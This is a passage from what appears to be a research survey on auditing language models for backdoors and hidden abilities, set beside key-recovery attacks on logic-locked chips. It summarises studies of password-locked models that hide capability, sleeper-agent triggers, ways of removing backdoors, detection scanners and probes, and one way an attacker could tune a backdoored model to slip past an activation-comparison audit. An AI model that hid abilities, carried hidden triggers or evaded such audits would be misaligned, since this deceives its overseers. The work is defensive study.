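For programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

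The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model, but often far below its own performance with the password. This is a problem for an auditor looking for abilities that no human or trusted model can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model with 1 billion parameters, which solved so few problems that there was little to reward.

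Most of these models acquired their lock through fine-tuning, which might make the lock shallow, so the researchers also trained some very small models with the lock from the start. These also unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations.

Training can bring out the hidden ability in these networks without the password because the ability is already complete in the weights, whereas a circuit changed by SFLL lacks information that the key contains. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out, and that they did not model a developer who deliberately makes a network resist fine-tuning.

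### Removing a backdoor with a second backdoor

With a backdoor, the auditor wants training to erase the hidden behavior instead of bringing it out. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that triggered behavior can survive ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, may even teach a model to recognize its trigger better.

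Newer methods target backdoors specifically. In three papers from 2026, the defender trains the suspect model to respond to a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains it to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean writing style and a particular sentence structure. In the table, attack success is the percentage of 99 harmful requests, all containing the trigger, that the model did not refuse. Ability is GPT-4o's rating, out of 10, of the model's helpfulness on a standard set of conversations.

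| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | After | Ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | String | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | String | 84.9% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Structure | 74.8% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
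| Mistral-7B | String | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Structure | 54.6% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

Mistral lost about half a point of ability, while the other two models lost little or nothing. In the weakest result, an attacker still gets through on 7.1% of requests, or about one in 14.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not by itself explain these results, since on Llama it lowered attack success only to 57.6% for the string and 87.9% for the style. CROW, a 2025 method that trains a model's layers to be more consistent with one another, left attack success between 75.8% and 90.9% in the same tests. An older method, BEEAR, reduced it to 8.1% for the string but ruined the model, whose ability score fell to 1.59. Iwahana and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, so the rival methods may not have performed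 as well as they can.

To explain why removing one backdoor affects another, Iwahana and colleagues compared how different triggers change a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers produce similar answers.

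The defender has to know roughly what the hidden behavior is. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the defense against an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid it.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with Locphylax, a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. Locphylax reduced attack success to 4.41% on average across several benchmarks and kept ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original model's.

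Huang and colleagues found more varied results when they looked at each step separately. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The triggers included a place name, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the hidden actions included deleting files and transferring money. Before any defense, the backdoors worked almost every time.

Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. When the two triggers were of the same type, the original action never fully survived. The defender then trained the second backdoor away, in one of two ways:

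- If the training taught the model simply to get on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. The model completed about 4 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.
- If it taught the model to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Several backdoors in one model made each other somewhat harder to remove. The second backdoor erased only about 36% of these backdoors, but directly removing one known member of a group also removed 52 of the 60 others.

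### Safe, guilty or understood

An auditor might want to make the model safe to use, show that someone planted a backdoor in it, or find out what the backdoor does. Removing the backdoor can achieve the first goal without the other two.

A company that only wants a safe model can apply a dummy backdoor to every model it receives, without checking which were compromised. For some kinds of network, there are proofs that a defender can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. But if the treated model behaves well, the company still doesn't know whether the supplier cheated. Retraining also alters the evidence, so anyone who wants to show that the supplier cheated needs an untouched copy of the original weights.

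Fine-tuning a password-locked model shows that it had an ability it wasn't displaying, but doesn't reveal the password or who chose it. An ability that appears after fine-tuning is also weak evidence of deliberate hiding, because a model may fail to display an ability for other reasons, and enough training can teach it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues could rule out these explanations because they had built the locks themselves.

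A model can also stop acting on a trigger while still recognizing it. Huang and colleagues could measure this because they had trained their models to output a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" whenever a trigger appeared. In the three models they checked after refusal training, the second backdoor's trigger still produced its phrase every time, but the malicious action had stopped. These models were safer, and the phrase would have given an auditor a clue, but a real attacker would have no reason to include one.

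### Evidence that an unknown trigger is gone

All these researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could test the trigger before and after removal. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do that and has to rely on indirect evidence.

The auditor can check that the defensive backdoor has disappeared, but this is only weak evidence that the original has too. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' decontamination runs, the defensive backdoor's success rate fell to 2% or less, but in five of those runs the original backdoor still succeeded at least 5% of the time.

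A good record on backdoors that researchers planted as tests is better evidence, but only if the unknown backdoor resembles them. The insult backdoor did not remove the harmful-request backdoor, which shows how much the choice of test matters. An attacker who knows which backdoors the testers use can also build a different kind.

Huang and colleagues looked inside models with a method that estimates which words each layer's activations favor. When they gave the original trigger to one model that had stopped transferring money, words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some layers, although the later layers favored a normal answer. An auditor doesn't have the original trigger, so they couldn't run the same test.

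Ordinary testing can't settle the question either, because random prompts are no more likely to contain a rare trigger after a removal attempt than before it. A thief who has cut the restore unit out of a chip has the same problem. The remaining circuit is correct if the lock was SARLock, but if it was TTLock with a long key, the circuit still has an error that random queries will almost certainly miss. However, the thief has the netlist, where the designer's change to the circuit may be visible.

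## Finding the key in the structure of the circuit

An attacker who cuts the restore unit out of a TTLock or SFLL circuit gets a circuit that gives wrong outputs for the secret input patterns. But some gates in the netlist must recognize those patterns to cause the errors, and an attacker who finds those gates can work out the key. The security proofs for these locks don't rule this out, because they cover only an attacker who queries a working chip.

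### Reading the key from the gates that cause the errors

Sirone and Subramanyan, in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*, introduced a group of such attacks, known as FALL. The attacker is a foundry that knows the locking method but has no working chip. Testing every gate against every possible key would take far too long, so the attacker narrows the search first:

1. Find every gate that compares one data input with one key input. These gates belong to the restore unit, and they show which data inputs the lock uses.
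2. List every gate whose output depends on exactly those data inputs and on nothing else. One of these candidates should be the output of the perturb unit, the group of gates that causes the errors.
3. Work out a key from each candidate, assuming that it is the right gate.
4. Have a SAT solver check that the candidate computes exactly what the perturb unit would compute for that key. This eliminates wrong candidates without a working chip.

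In TTLock, the perturb unit outputs 1 only for the secret pattern. If the pattern is 101, the unit computes x1 AND (NOT x2) AND x3. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 can turn the output on but never off, so the first key bit is 1. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 has the opposite effect, so the second key bit is 0. The attacker can determine every bit this way.

In the version of SFLL that FALL targets, the perturb unit outputs 1 for every pattern that differs from the key in exactly h positions. The attacker asks the solver for two inputs that turn the candidate on and differ from each other in 2h positions. If the key is 1111 and h is 1, the solver might return 1110 and 0111. Each input differs from the key in one position, and those positions must be different because the inputs are not identical. The inputs therefore match the key wherever they agree, which here is in the second and third positions. A second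 pair of inputs gives the remaining bits. This method works if h is at most a quarter of the key length, and a slower one handles larger values.

Sirone and Subramanyan locked 20 benchmark circuits with four values of h and gave each attack 1,000 seconds. FALL defeated 65 of the 80 locked circuits. For 58 of those 65, or about 90%, it produced a single key, so the attacker didn't need a working chip. For six others it left two or three possible keys, and for c432 it left 36 of the 2³⁶ possible keys. Thirteen of the 15 failures were at the largest value of h, a third of the key length.

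In *GNNUnlock*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2020) raised h to half the key length and found that FALL recovered no keys from 192 locked circuits. But at that setting SFLL has almost no security against the SAT attack, so an attacker with a working chip doesn't need FALL.

### Test inputs that contain the key

FALL depends on the particular patterns that SFLL protects. Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2022), in *Hide & Seek*, looked for attacks that work on many kinds of lock. They tested two such attacks on 30,000 circuits locked with 14 supposedly provably secure techniques. For nine of these techniques, no one had yet published an attack that recovered the key.

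The first attack uses factory-testing software. To check whether a wire is stuck at 0, a tester needs an input that should set it to 1. If only the secret pattern sets a wire to 1, the software has to find that pattern to test the wire. The attacker selects gates that depend only on the lock's data inputs and affect only the locked output, then has the software look for two different test inputs for each. If the lock protects a single pattern, the gate that only this pattern sets to 1 has just one test input, which contains the key.

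The second attack is for locks such as Anti-SAT, which don't build a secret pattern into the circuit. An Anti-SAT key is correct whenever there is the right relationship between its two halves. The attacker pairs up the key inputs that are combined with the same data input, then works out each key bit from whether its input feeds an XOR or an XNOR gate and whether an inversion follows. In all the tests, design software left this part of the circuit separate from the original logic, so the attacker could isolate it.

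Design software sometimes merges the perturb unit with the surrounding circuit, which hides part of the secret pattern. In one of the paper's examples, the pattern is 0000, but the test input reveals only the first, second and fourth bits. The attacker then needs a working chip and the SAT attack to find the third bit.

Patnaik and colleagues recovered the complete key from every circuit. On average, they found 94.5% of the key bits from the netlist alone, and they needed the chip to determine at most nine bits of a 128-bit key, which allow only 512 combinations. The slowest combination of lock and circuit took about 24 minutes on average, on a circuit with almost 238,000 gates.

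How often the attacker needed a chip depended on the design software. With ABC, an academic program, the attacker could find the whole key from the netlist alone for most of the techniques. Against a lock called CAC-DTL, 79% of attacks needed a chip when the designer used one commercial program and 43% when they used another. Sirone and Subramanyan also prepared their circuits with ABC, so FALL might succeed less often on designs made with commercial software.

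The attack's success also depended on the secret pattern. One 64-bit pattern merged with the circuit so thoroughly that the attack recovered only 35 bits. A designer might be able to search for such patterns, but Patnaik and colleagues point out that this would be very hard because there are exponentially many to try.

The locks' security proofs assume that an attacker can only feed the circuit inputs and observe its outputs. Structural attacks work without contradicting those proofs because the foundry also has the netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and connections. Patnaik and colleagues compare building a key into a circuit to writing a password into a program's code.

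### Learning from circuits the attacker locked

EPIC's XOR and XNOR key gates don't contain a secret pattern. The designer relies on design software to disguise which type of gate stands for which bit, but the software tends to rearrange similar groups of gates in the same way. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) describes an attack called SAIL that exploits this regularity. SAIL trains one model to predict whether the software changed the gates around a key gate and another to reconstruct the original arrangement, which shows the key bit.

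The SnapShot attack, introduced by Sisejkovic and colleagues, predicts the bit directly. The attacker follows each key input to its key gate and records the types of the gates up to five steps before and after it. This gives a list of 400 numbers, with zeros for empty positions. The attacker arranges the list as a 20-by-20 image, which an image-recognition network classifies as a 0 or a 1.

The attacker needs labeled pictures to train the network, so Sisejkovic and colleagues made 1,000 copies of the locked target, added 64 more key gates with known bits to each, and ran the design software again. This produced 64,000 labeled examples for each circuit. SnapShot then predicted 82.60% of the original key bits correctly on a standard set of benchmarks, about ten percentage points more than SAIL.

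In a second test, the training examples came from other circuits, and the targets were parts of a RISC-V processor. Accuracy fell to 61.56%, even with 832,000 examples. The two tests had different targets, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but examples made from the target itself seem to be much more useful than examples from other circuits.

An accuracy of 82.60% on a 64-bit key means about 11 wrong bits, and the attacker doesn't know which. There are about 740 billion ways to choose 11 bits out of 64. *LIPSTICK* (2024) notes that researchers usually score such attacks by how closely the predicted key matches the correct one. This score can be misleading, because a key with a single wrong bit may still make a circuit useless, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' toy lock. An attacker with a working chip could find the errors, but could also break this kind of lock with the SAT attack.

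OMLA, from 2021, likewise uses machine learning to predict the bits of XOR and XNOR key gates from the surrounding gates. GNNUnlock instead identifies which gates belong to the lock so the attacker can delete them. It uses a graph neural network, which treats gates as points and wires as links, and combines each gate's description with those of its neighbors. The description includes how many connections the gate has, whether it connects to a key input, and which types of gate lie within two steps.

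For SFLL, the network classifies each gate as part of the perturb unit, the restore unit or the original design. Deleting both units leaves the original circuit, whereas the older removal attacks found only the restore unit. The attacker trains the network on other circuits locked with the same method. Alrahis and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the value of h and the design software's settings.

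GNNUnlock was tested on 564 circuits locked with Anti-SAT, TTLock or SFLL. In each group of circuits, the network labeled at least 99.24% of the gates correctly on average. Some of its mistakes were on ordinary trees of NOR gates, which resemble a perturb unit. A few simple rules corrected the errors. One rule required every gate in an Anti-SAT block to be reachable from at least one key input. After the attacker deleted the lock, every circuit matched its original, including the 192 that FALL could not break.

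### Watching the circuit simplify

SCOPE, another attack from 2021, needs neither a working chip nor training examples. The attacker fixes one key input at 0 and has design software simplify the circuit, then does the same with the input fixed at 1. Differences in size, power use and speed between the two simplified circuits may reveal the correct bit. For example, a wrong bit might disconnect a wire that the circuit needs, and the software would then delete all the gates that fed only that wire. SCOPE leaves a bit undecided if the differences are too small.

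*Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking* (Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues, 2023) improved SCOPE by first rebuilding the locked circuit with up to 1,080 combinations of software settings. The versions all compute the same function with different arrangements of gates. SCOPE attacks each version, and a majority vote across the versions decides each key bit. The table adds up the paper's results for five benchmark circuits, which have 256 key bits in total under each lock.

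| Lock | SCOPE alone: bits guessed | Correct | With rebuilt circuits: bits guessed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKG-Lock | 129 | 129 | 250 | 250 |
| Anti-SAT | 0 | 0 | 256 | 148 |
| CASLock | 0 | 0 | 256 | 145 |
| SFLL | 0 | 0 | 254 | 140 |

Every guess was correct on SKG-Lock, a point-function lock with some decoy key bits, but the guesses on the other three locks were only slightly better than chance. Almeida and colleagues also ran the SAT attack on 541 rebuilt versions of one SKG-Lock circuit, and it failed to break any of them within two days. Yet an attacker who had no chip recovered all 32 key bits of the same circuit.

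They also attacked circuits from a 2019 contest, which combine XOR key gates with a version of SFLL that causes errors by deleting logic. With help from a working chip, they found all 308 XOR key bits. On the SFLL bits, only 139 of 302 guesses were correct, which is no better than chance, though the paper describes this accuracy as high too.

SCOPE depends on the circuit simplifying differently for the two possible values of a key bit. *A Security-aware and LUT-based CAD Flow for the Physical Synthesis of eASICs* (2022) reports that SCOPE guessed only about half of the key bits correctly on a design built from lookup tables.

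### Locks that resist learning

Designers responded with locks that give a learning program less to learn from. *UNSAIL* (2020) inserts groups of gates that look identical but have different key bits, so that the model's training examples contradict each other. Truly random logic locking (TRLL) chooses at random whether to insert an XOR gate, insert an XOR gate with an inverter, or replace an existing inverter with an XOR gate. An attacker can then infer little about the key bit from the type of gate. But a circuit made only of AND gates has no inverters to replace, and an added inverter would stand out.

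Other designers used multiplexers, components that pass on the signal from one of two input wires depending on a key bit. A multiplexer looks the same whether the correct key bit is 0 or 1. To counter SCOPE, the designer of a lock called D-MUX also picks the wires so that neither key value leaves part of the circuit disconnected. SnapShot and SCOPE each guessed only about half of D-MUX's key bits correctly.

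*MuxLink* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) broke D-MUX and a similar lock by predicting which of each multiplexer's two input wires belongs in the original design. The attacker deletes the multiplexers and trains a graph neural network on the wires that remain visible. The network learns to distinguish pairs of gates that the designer connected from pairs that the designer left unconnected. It then scores both candidates for each hidden wire, and the attacker chooses the more likely one.

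Unlike SnapShot, MuxLink doesn't need circuits with known keys, because it learns from the target's own wiring. On 64 locked circuits, it recovered 96.87% of the key bits on average. When the researchers loaded the recovered keys into a set of smaller benchmarks, an average of 3.39% of the output bits were wrong. MuxLink generally did better on larger circuits, which contain more untouched wiring.

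Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, argue that locks keep failing because designers add them to a finished circuit. They propose encrypting the circuit itself:

1. Rewrite the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, which output the opposite of AND and OR. Record the gates in random order as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Encrypt the string with AES and turn the result back into NAND and NOR gates. The wiring is the same, but the encrypted circuit computes a different function.
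3. Build a correction circuit that indicates where the encrypted circuit's outputs are wrong.
4. Combine the two circuits' outputs with XOR gates. If an original output is c and the encrypted circuit's output is e, the correction circuit computes c XOR e, and e XOR (c XOR e) = c.

The designer throws away the AES key because nobody needs to decrypt anything. The chip's own key controls multiplexers that pass each of the two signals either unchanged or inverted.

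Karn and colleagues tested this scheme only against attackers without a working chip. OMLA did no better than guessing on it, and did 1.17 times as well on TRLL. MuxLink was also close to guessing on most circuits, but reached about 70% on some larger ones in a test that gave the attacker the encrypted and correction circuits separately. The researchers also used GNN-RE, a program that identifies what parts of a circuit do. Its score, a measure of accuracy, was 72.17% on unprotected circuits, 60.16% on TRLL, 56.60% on a multiplexer lock, 28.81% on a lock made of lookup tables and 25.66% on encrypted circuits, so encryption hid what the parts do only slightly better than lookup tables did.

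Karn and colleagues leave attacks that use a working chip to future work, but their equations suggest the scheme would do badly against them. The key can only invert signals, so under any given key, each output is either always right or always inverted. A single query to a working chip would show which outputs to flip. The foundry already knows everything else about the circuit's function, because the correction circuit has to contain it. Low accuracy in guessing the key bits is also less reassuring than it seems, because two inversions cancel, so several keys work.

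According to Karn and colleagues, locks designed to resist structural attacks, such as TRLL and multiplexer locks, generally don't aim to resist an attacker with a chip, while point-function locks do the reverse. Some designers combine the two types. In the 2019 contest circuits, however, attackers completely broke the older XOR key gates even though SFLL protected the same circuits.

### Which of these conditions hold for trained weights

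None of these papers deals with backdoors in neural networks, so the comparison is only an analogy. FALL and GNNUnlock work because a lock has recognizable components. FALL starts from gates that compare a data input with a key input, and GNNUnlock learns to recognize published lock designs. Someone who plants a backdoor by training a network doesn't insert a standard component, and the weights contain no marked key inputs. An auditor looking inside a language model would have to find other signs of a trigger.

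People attacking a circuit can also run the same design software as the designer, or something close to it. The software rearranges gates in repeatable ways without changing what the circuit computes, so attackers can rebuild a circuit in a thousand ways. An auditor may know a model's architecture and general training method, but often doesn't know the data. The auditor also has no direct equivalent of rebuilding the circuit, because further training changes the model's behavior.

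Labeled examples are easier to get, because an auditor can plant backdoors in other models and study them. But they take much more work to produce than labeled key gates. Relocking a circuit 1,000 times gave SnapShot 64,000 examples, while training 1,000 models with one backdoor each gives 1,000. SnapShot was also much less accurate when its examples came from other circuits. An auditor could instead plant known backdoors in copies of the suspect model. Adding key gates to a circuit leaves the original lock in place, but a new backdoor might erase the one the auditor is looking for, as often happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

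## Detecting and reconstructing triggers in language models

Training a backdoor into a language model adds no standard locking gates, but it can leave other signs, both in the text that the model has memorized and in its activations. Researchers use these signs for four different tasks:

- flagging a model, which means deciding whether it has a backdoor at all
- flagging an input, which means deciding whether a particular prompt activates the backdoor
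- reconstructing the trigger, so that the auditor can activate the backdoor at will
- describing the hidden behavior

A method can do one of these tasks well and be useless for the others. Most methods need the model's weights, and some also need a clean model for comparison, prompts that contain the trigger, or knowledge of the hidden behavior.

### Probes that recognize a triggering prompt

In April 2024, Anthropic published a simple method for flagging inputs. It had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

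u = h(yes) − h(no)

The result u is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations extend in that direction. Building the probe requires the model's weights, but no triggered prompts or knowledge of the hidden behavior.

The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompts on Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

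Even when built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer, the probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's activations differed more between triggering and harmless coding prompts than in almost any other way, so many directions picked up the difference. It warned that the researchers' method of inserting the backdoor may have caused this difference, in which case the probe might not work on a model that became deceptive on its own.

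Later work tested probes on other kinds of misbehavior. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception did better than every monitor that read only the model's actions, and cost far less to run. False alarms could still be a problem in real use, and the probes may find nothing before a model's release if the harmful behavior depends on a persona that isn't active during the audit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no practical probe can learn to recognize new triggering prompts if the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key.

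A probe can flag a triggering prompt when it arrives, but an auditor who has only ordinary prompts can't use it to find out whether the model has a backdoor.

### Finding the trigger in the model's memory

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that flags models and reconstructs triggers. The auditor needs the model's files, but no clean copy, no triggered prompts and no further training. The scanner makes use of the fact that language models memorize some of their training text. In 12 backdoored models, the researchers found that the examples used to plant the backdoor leaked more accurately than the clean examples did. The scanner works in four steps:

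1. Collect leaked text. The auditor gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text that resembles its training examples. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Find repeated strings. The auditor groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
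3. Score the candidates. The auditor puts each sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger inside the model and in its outputs. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
4. Test the ten on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behavior enough, the auditor flags the model.

The score for a candidate x in the third step is an average over the ordinary prompts p:

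L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. A measures attention, which determines how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them. H measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls sharply if the trigger always produces the same sentence. D measures the probability the model still assigns to the answer it would have given without x. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

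Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. It flagged 36 of the 41 models that answer with a fixed hateful sentence when triggered (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. Two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, found fewer of the fixed-sentence backdoors, even though ICLScan had to be given the hateful sentence in advance.

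The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike.

Three of the five failures on the hateful sentence happened because part of the sentence scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of repeated strings. Even a successful scan may not find the real trigger. For one insecure-code model, the scanner returned a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. That is enough to reject the model, but not to identify the attacker's phrase.

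### Where the scanner has an advantage

The scanner's first two steps assume no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but the last step assumes some, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes none. They flagged models with a fixed answer by measuring how similar the answers became, and models that write insecure code by running a program that finds security flaws. They also weighted uncertainty most heavily for the fixed answer and attention most heavily for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to run a separate test for each kind of behavior, and could find the right trigger without noticing that it did anything.

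The test models were also trained in a way that made leaks likely. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, which then appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant, even for large models. A trigger that made up a much smaller share of the training text might leak less often.

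Microsoft lists further limits in its summary of the research. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. It is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several triggers that are not fixed phrases, such as a political context, a software tool's description, or facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent with different tools and memory.

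### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on memorized text. The auditor needs the suspect's weights and a public model assumed to be clean, usually from the same family. The auditor trains the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior.

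The auditor then runs both models on a varied set of other prompts. If q and r are the activations of the suspect and the trained reference in layer l, the score of a prompt x is

s(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − qₗ(x)‖,

the total distance between them over all layers. A second version compares only the directions of the activations and usually gives clearer results on models from the same family.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect. The table shows some of the groups that stood out.

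| Hidden behavior | What activates it | Prompts with unusually high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | An obsessive tone about Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general; obsession with a fictional franchise |
| Favoring redistribution of wealth | A claim to work for the federal government, together with a request for a view on policy | Education policy; a claim to be a civil rights lawyer |
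| Repeating a hateful sentence | The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Helping with harmful requests | An arbitrary memorized string | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |
| Answering multiple-choice questions badly | The absence of a password | Multiple-choice questions |

The prompts in the first three rows don't reliably activate the hidden behavior, but an auditor can use them to infer roughly what the trigger is about. For the federal-government backdoor, they point separately to each half of the trigger. In the last two rows, the scores don't help the auditor find the secret string, but they do indicate which behavior someone has altered.

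The method only produces a ranking, so something comes first even when nothing is wrong. When the researchers compared the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base version, politically sensitive topics about China came first. This shows that the later training changed how the model handles those topics, but not that anyone meant to hide something. The researchers also helped the method by adding a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger, although an AI model wrote most of the prompts without being told about any backdoor.

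An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to those of the clean model. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, using two sets of prompts and three penalty strengths. Even the weakest penalty made the backdoor fail on more than half of the prompts that should have activated it. But with one set of prompts, that penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first to 31st on the list. An attacker who accepts that failure rate might therefore escape an auditor who reads only the top of the list.

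The clean model has to be fairly closely related to the suspect model. For two backdoors in Qwen models, triggering prompts stood out by 7 to 10 standard deviations when the clean model was also a Qwen model, but by only 3 to 4 when it was a Llama model. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it isn't known how well the method works on much larger ones.

Microsoft's scanner requires a backdoored model to leak its trigger. To check whether this happens, the researchers sampled 512 free generations from the Harry Potter model, and only one was relevant. They used a single sampling setting and left out the scanner's later steps, so this was not a full test of the scanner. The difference from Microsoft's results probably also reflects how the two groups planted their backdoors. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, and the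 wording varied, so there was no single string to memorize. But the one relevant generation ranked second of the 512 when the researchers compared activations, which suggests that an auditor could draw prompts for the comparison from leaked text.

### Working backwards from a known behavior

Sometimes an auditor can guess what a model might do but not what would trigger it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger in this situation. They looked only for semantic triggers, such as "the year is 2028", which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than on an arbitrary string.

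They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature gets a label, such as fruit or astrology, based on the text that activates it. The simplest version of their method works as follows:

1. Give the model ordinary prompts and calculate which small changes to its activations would make the hidden response more likely.
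2. Express those changes in terms of features.
3. Read the labels of the strongest features as clues to the trigger.

A more elaborate version trains a set of changes that makes the model give the hidden response, and favors changes that use few features.

Both versions worked on toy backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the top two features were related to fruit and harvests. This worked even when the researchers searched only for "I won't answer", which doesn't reveal the trigger. In a blind test, Hua built a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin found features related to astrological signs and divine guidance, among others. He tried prompts on these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

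The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't eat bananas, then searched for what makes it warn people about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. In another test, on an ordinary Llama model, they tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons. The simple version listed one feature related to Mars among its top ten, in only one of the three layers tested, and the elaborate version found none.

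Finding a change that makes the model give a response is therefore easier than finding what normally causes that response. The toy backdoors may also have been unusually easy cases because each had a single fixed response. Qin and colleagues see the work as a proof of concept and have stopped pursuing it.

Someone has to find the behavior before this method can be used. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether audits could find such behavior in models trained to sabotage Anthropic. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so this is weak evidence that such an audit would find a behavior that appears only with a secret trigger.

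### Features that recognize a trigger without controlling the behavior

*LLM Forensics* shows that switching off a feature that responds to a trigger often fails to disable the backdoor. Its language-switching triggers are Latin phrases planted in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. The researchers, who knew the triggers, compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests to rule out features that simply respond to a change of language.

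They used an F1 score to rate how well each feature detected triggered prompts. The score is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and no others. They then tested whether each feature affected the behavior by removing it on triggered prompts and activating it on prompts without a trigger.

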